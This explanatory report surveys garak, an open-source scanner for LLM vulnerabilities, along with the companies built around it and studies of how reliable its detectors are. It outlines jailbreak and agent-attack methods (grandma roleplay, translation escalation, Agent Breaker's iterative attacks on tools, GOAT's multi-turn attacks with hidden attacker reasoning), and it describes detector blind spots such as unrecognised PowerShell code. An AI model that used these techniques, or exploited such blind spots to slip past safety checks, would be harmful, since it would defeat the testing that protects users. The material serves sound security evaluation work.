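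The free edition came with 179 community probes in 35 families and six probes from the bounty programme, according to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*. Customers of the paid edition get nearly 500 more that 0DIN has not yet made public. The six free bounty probes equal only about 1% of that number, though Mozilla called the free share "a meaningful portion" of its researchers' findings. Holding some back has a security purpose, because publishing an attack before anyone has fixed the weakness helps attackers, but Mozilla also sells early warning of these attacks. 0DIN also announced contributions to garak and to PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming framework, and AVID's 2026 release included results from 0DIN's jailbreak scans.

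Open Core Ventures, an investor that builds companies around open-source projects, launched RedBolt AI in August 2025 under the name "Garak". In *HTTPS for AI*, Lindberg (2025) called it the commercial evolution of garak and of NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for restricting what an AI application can do. RedBolt's founder, Divya Chitimalla, who previously worked on phishing detection at Google, said large companies already used garak but had to hire security specialists and build their own systems around it. The paid product offered hosting, dashboards and protection for agents' tools, memory and planning, which Chitimalla said was "not part of open source". Lindberg also wrote that 67% of customer-service agents were vulnerable to prompt injection, but didn't say who had tested them or how, so the figure is of little use.

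RedBolt's known contributions to garak are modest. In the release notes for version 0.12.0, seven weeks before the launch, NVIDIA (2025) credited the account dchiitmalla, probably Chitimalla's, with reorganising the probes for leaked training data and with some tests for Llava, a model that can read images. The company's original name could easily have made customers think it ran the open project. garak's licence doesn't cover its trademarks, which may be why the name changed, though the company's reason isn't public.

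NVIDIA contributes the most to garak, backing the project and employing its main developers. It also uses garak in its own products. NVIDIA's *Safety and Security Evaluation* describes garak as one of the tests in the company's NeMo evaluation tools, where users can run it from a ready-made package alongside a test for harmful content. Some of garak's defaults use NVIDIA's services. For example, its probe for attacking agents calls a second model through NIM, NVIDIA's model service, unless the user chooses another.

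Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has come closest to Vijil's customised testing. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a preview feature, not yet recommended for production, that runs on garak. A customer can describe a type of harmful request in plain language, such as questions about the pay of a particular bank's executives. One model writes varied prompts on that subject, garak sends them to the system under test, and another model judges the replies. If the system refuses a prompt, garak tries again with stronger attacks, including translation into Chinese and a model that keeps rewriting the request. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a Red Hat tutorial, teaches developers to use garak directly.

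Red Hat's feature shows that a company can use garak to make tests for a single customer, so Vijil's customising its tests is no evidence that it doesn't use garak. A headline figure also depends heavily on how a company counts failures. Red Hat counts a prompt as unsafe if any attempt with it succeeds. In the earlier example, where 40 prompts out of 100 each worked once in five tries, garak's failure rate was 8%, but Red Hat's would be 40%.

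All of these companies name garak openly, and RedBolt and 0DIN used the connection to promote their products. Vijil would not necessarily do the same if it used garak, because this comparison could only include companies that disclosed their use of it.

A company can also borrow from garak without running it. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* describes PyRIT tests that imitate garak's encoding probes. They cover 17 encodings and by default use the same list of slurs and the same malicious web code as garak. So finding garak's prompts in one of Vijil's tests wouldn't prove that Vijil was running garak.

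Giskard, a company with its own open-source scanner, is connected to AVID. *AVID Announces Integration with Giskard Scan*, by Matteo Dora and Majumdar, describes how users can turn a Giskard scan into AVID reports with one command and submit them if they wish. Giskard's detectors have AVID categories by default, as garak's probes do. Dora led Giskard's work on LLM safety, and the post identifies Majumdar as a co-founder of Vijil. Majumdar was helping another testing company contribute to AVID while at Vijil, which suggests that he treated the database as a shared resource. The announcement doesn't show how many Giskard users submitted reports, and Majumdar didn't list Giskard among the sources for AVID's 2026 release.

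### How often garak's detectors are wrong

Mistakes in garak's detectors carry over to any product that uses them. Fujitsu researchers measured these mistakes in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), in what they believed was the first hands-on comparison of such scanners. They tested Llama 3, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o with each of four scanners: garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval (Meta's tool for testing models that write code). They used roughly 5,000 prompts, most of them from garak.

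The researchers then labelled 1,045 responses by hand, 350 of them from garak's tests, and compared their labels with the scanners' results. They left out ambiguous responses, which made the labels more reliable. But this probably also made the scanners look more accurate than they would be in ordinary use, where they have to classify ambiguous responses too.

garak's largest margin of error was 26%, which the researchers equated with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. It came from a group of tests that included misleading claims, run on Command R. garak had reported that 23% of those attacks succeeded, so the margin was larger than the result. For jailbreaks, garak's margin was between 11% and 17%, depending on the model. PyRIT and Giskard, which relied more on LLMs as judges, were more reliable on average, though PyRIT's margin reached almost 23% for longer conversations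 with Llama 3.

Some of the mistakes were simple. One garak detector missed a successful jailbreak because it searched for the label "ANTI-DAN:" and the model had left out the colon. LLM judges made stranger errors. Giskard's judge generated a requirement that the system offer users a way to report problems, then failed a model that had correctly refused to help hack a school's computers.

Brokman and colleagues also concluded that garak had the widest range of attacks and the most effective ones. The finding about effectiveness is less certain than the one about range because they measured effectiveness with the scanners' own error-prone detectors.

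Two of the same researchers took part in a follow-up that used a newer version of garak, 0.13.2. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 responses from three models and had each one judged by both garak's detectors and an LLM, Grok-4.1. The two judgments differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those categories.

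To estimate which was right, the researchers used another LLM, GPT-5.2, as a referee. Across the 22 categories, garak's detectors agreed with the referee 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. The results varied greatly by category:

| Attack category | garak's detectors | Grok-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Requests for malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
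| DAN jailbreaks | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Leaked training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Known virus and spam signatures | 100.0% | 97.8% |

These figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which isn't quite the same as accuracy. Erez labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, which is reassuring, but the sample was small and only one person checked it. Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 may also make similar mistakes, which would make Grok-4.1 look better than it is. The 2% for misleading claims is so low that reversing the detector's answers would give about 98% agreement. The detector and GPT-5.2 were probably using different definitions of a successful attack.

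*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) separately supports the malware result. It examined malware attacks that garak had counted as failed and found that many of the responses did contain code. Garak's detector recognises code by typical patterns of text, but it had trouble with Python and had no patterns for PowerShell, a language for controlling Windows computers. Such errors make a model look safer than it is.

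Erez and colleagues found that using Grok-4.1 in place of only the few detectors where it helped most raised the overall accuracy of judging from 72% to 82%. This added 15 cents to the cost of a scan, which was about $14, while replacing every detector added $5.25. Accuracy was highest, at just under 90%, when 17 were replaced, because garak's own detectors did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories. A company selling a service based on garak, or anyone using the free version, could therefore get noticeably better results at little expense.

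garak's developers have since made the detectors' weaknesses easier to see. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how they test detectors on responses that people or LLMs have already labelled. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. The main score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

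In the invented scan of 500 responses described earlier, the detector flagged 40, of which 30 were real failures, and missed another 20 failures. Its precision is 75% (30 ÷ 40), its recall is 60% (30 ÷ 50), and its F1 score is about 0.67. garak rates any score above 0.6 and up to 0.8 as "good", so a detector can get that rating while missing two in five failures.

The example file in garak's documentation, dated January 2026, lists 38 evaluated detectors, and some others have no score yet. When at least 50 labelled responses are available, garak also reports a 95% bootstrap confidence interval for the F1 score. These figures help users decide how far to trust a detector but don't correct its results.

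Users can also compare a model's result with those of other recent models. garak's *Calibration* describes a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model's pass rate is above or below the average for that test. If other models pass 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a model that passes 45% of the time has a Z-score of +1.5. garak would rate that as much better than average, even though the model failed more than half the time.

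### Faults that a fixed library misses

A fixed set of prompts may miss the weak point of a particular application, and even a perfect detector can only judge the responses it gets. Webster makes this objection in *Promptfoo vs Garak*. Webster co-founded Promptfoo, a competing open-source tool that uses an AI model to write attacks for the application being tested. For a personnel chatbot, these might include asking for the salaries of everyone in engineering, or posing as the chief executive to demand the records of former employees. A general library of prompts is unlikely to contain those requests, and whether answering them is a failure depends on who is allowed to see the information.

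Vijil makes much the same case for customised tests. Webster also has something to sell, since Promptfoo has a paid edition, but the argument is sound. Webster's description of garak is less reliable. On the undated page, Webster calls garak's agent testing "limited" and says that it looks only at single replies.

That was closer to the truth in December 2024, when the adaptive probe NVIDIA listed was a GPT-2-based prototype that could only try to provoke toxic language. garak now has a probe called Agent Breaker, which attacks agents through their tools. According to its documentation, the user describes the agent and its tools, or the probe queries the agent for them. A second model looks for weaknesses in each tool, writes an attack and analyzes the response. If the attack fails, the model revises it and tries again in a new conversation, up to five times per tool by default.

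Another probe, GOAT, continues the same conversation over several turns. Its attacking model notes how the target responded, chooses a strategy and writes the next message. The target receives only the messages, while garak keeps the attacker's reasoning in a separate history.

garak's developers are also working on tests that take account of what an application is supposed to do. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* separates the technique of an attack from the behaviour it is trying to produce. One technique asks the model to play a fond relative who used to recite something at bedtime. The user can combine it with a request for a software licence key, hate speech or any other behaviour on garak's list. garak also aims to check whether the model will do the same thing when simply asked, since in that case the attack made no difference. The developers described this work as "experimental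 and incomplete as of July 2026", but Red Hat's preview already uses it and lets customers add categories of their own.

Webster's objection therefore no longer applies to all of garak, but it still applies to much of a default scan. Agent Breaker is off by default, and users have to know to request it by name. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) counts garak among the most widely adopted frameworks but notes that an operator must configure it and run it from the command line.

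Judging results is also a problem with adaptive probes, though in a different form. In Agent Breaker, the model that writes the attacks also decides whether they worked. garak's documentation for its multi-turn probes recommends using different models as attacker, target and judge, because one model in several roles may miss failures. *AMT-X* (2026), which proposes its own checklist-based method, similarly criticises garak and PyRIT for leaving the verdict to a single general-purpose judge. Neither Fujitsu study tested Promptfoo, so they can't show whether its tailored attacks find more real faults than garak's newer probes.

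garak's public library is likely to stay general, because its maintainers want it that way. garak's *Writing a Probe* asks for probes that are new, that come with evidence that they work and that contain a reasonable number of prompts, preferably at least 30. Every probe takes the maintainers' time and adds to the cost of users' scans. A test of one bank's refund policy would be of little use to anyone else, so the bank would have to write it or pay a company such as Vijil to do so. A shared set of fixed prompts is better for comparing models, or two versions of the same application, because each one faces the same attacks.
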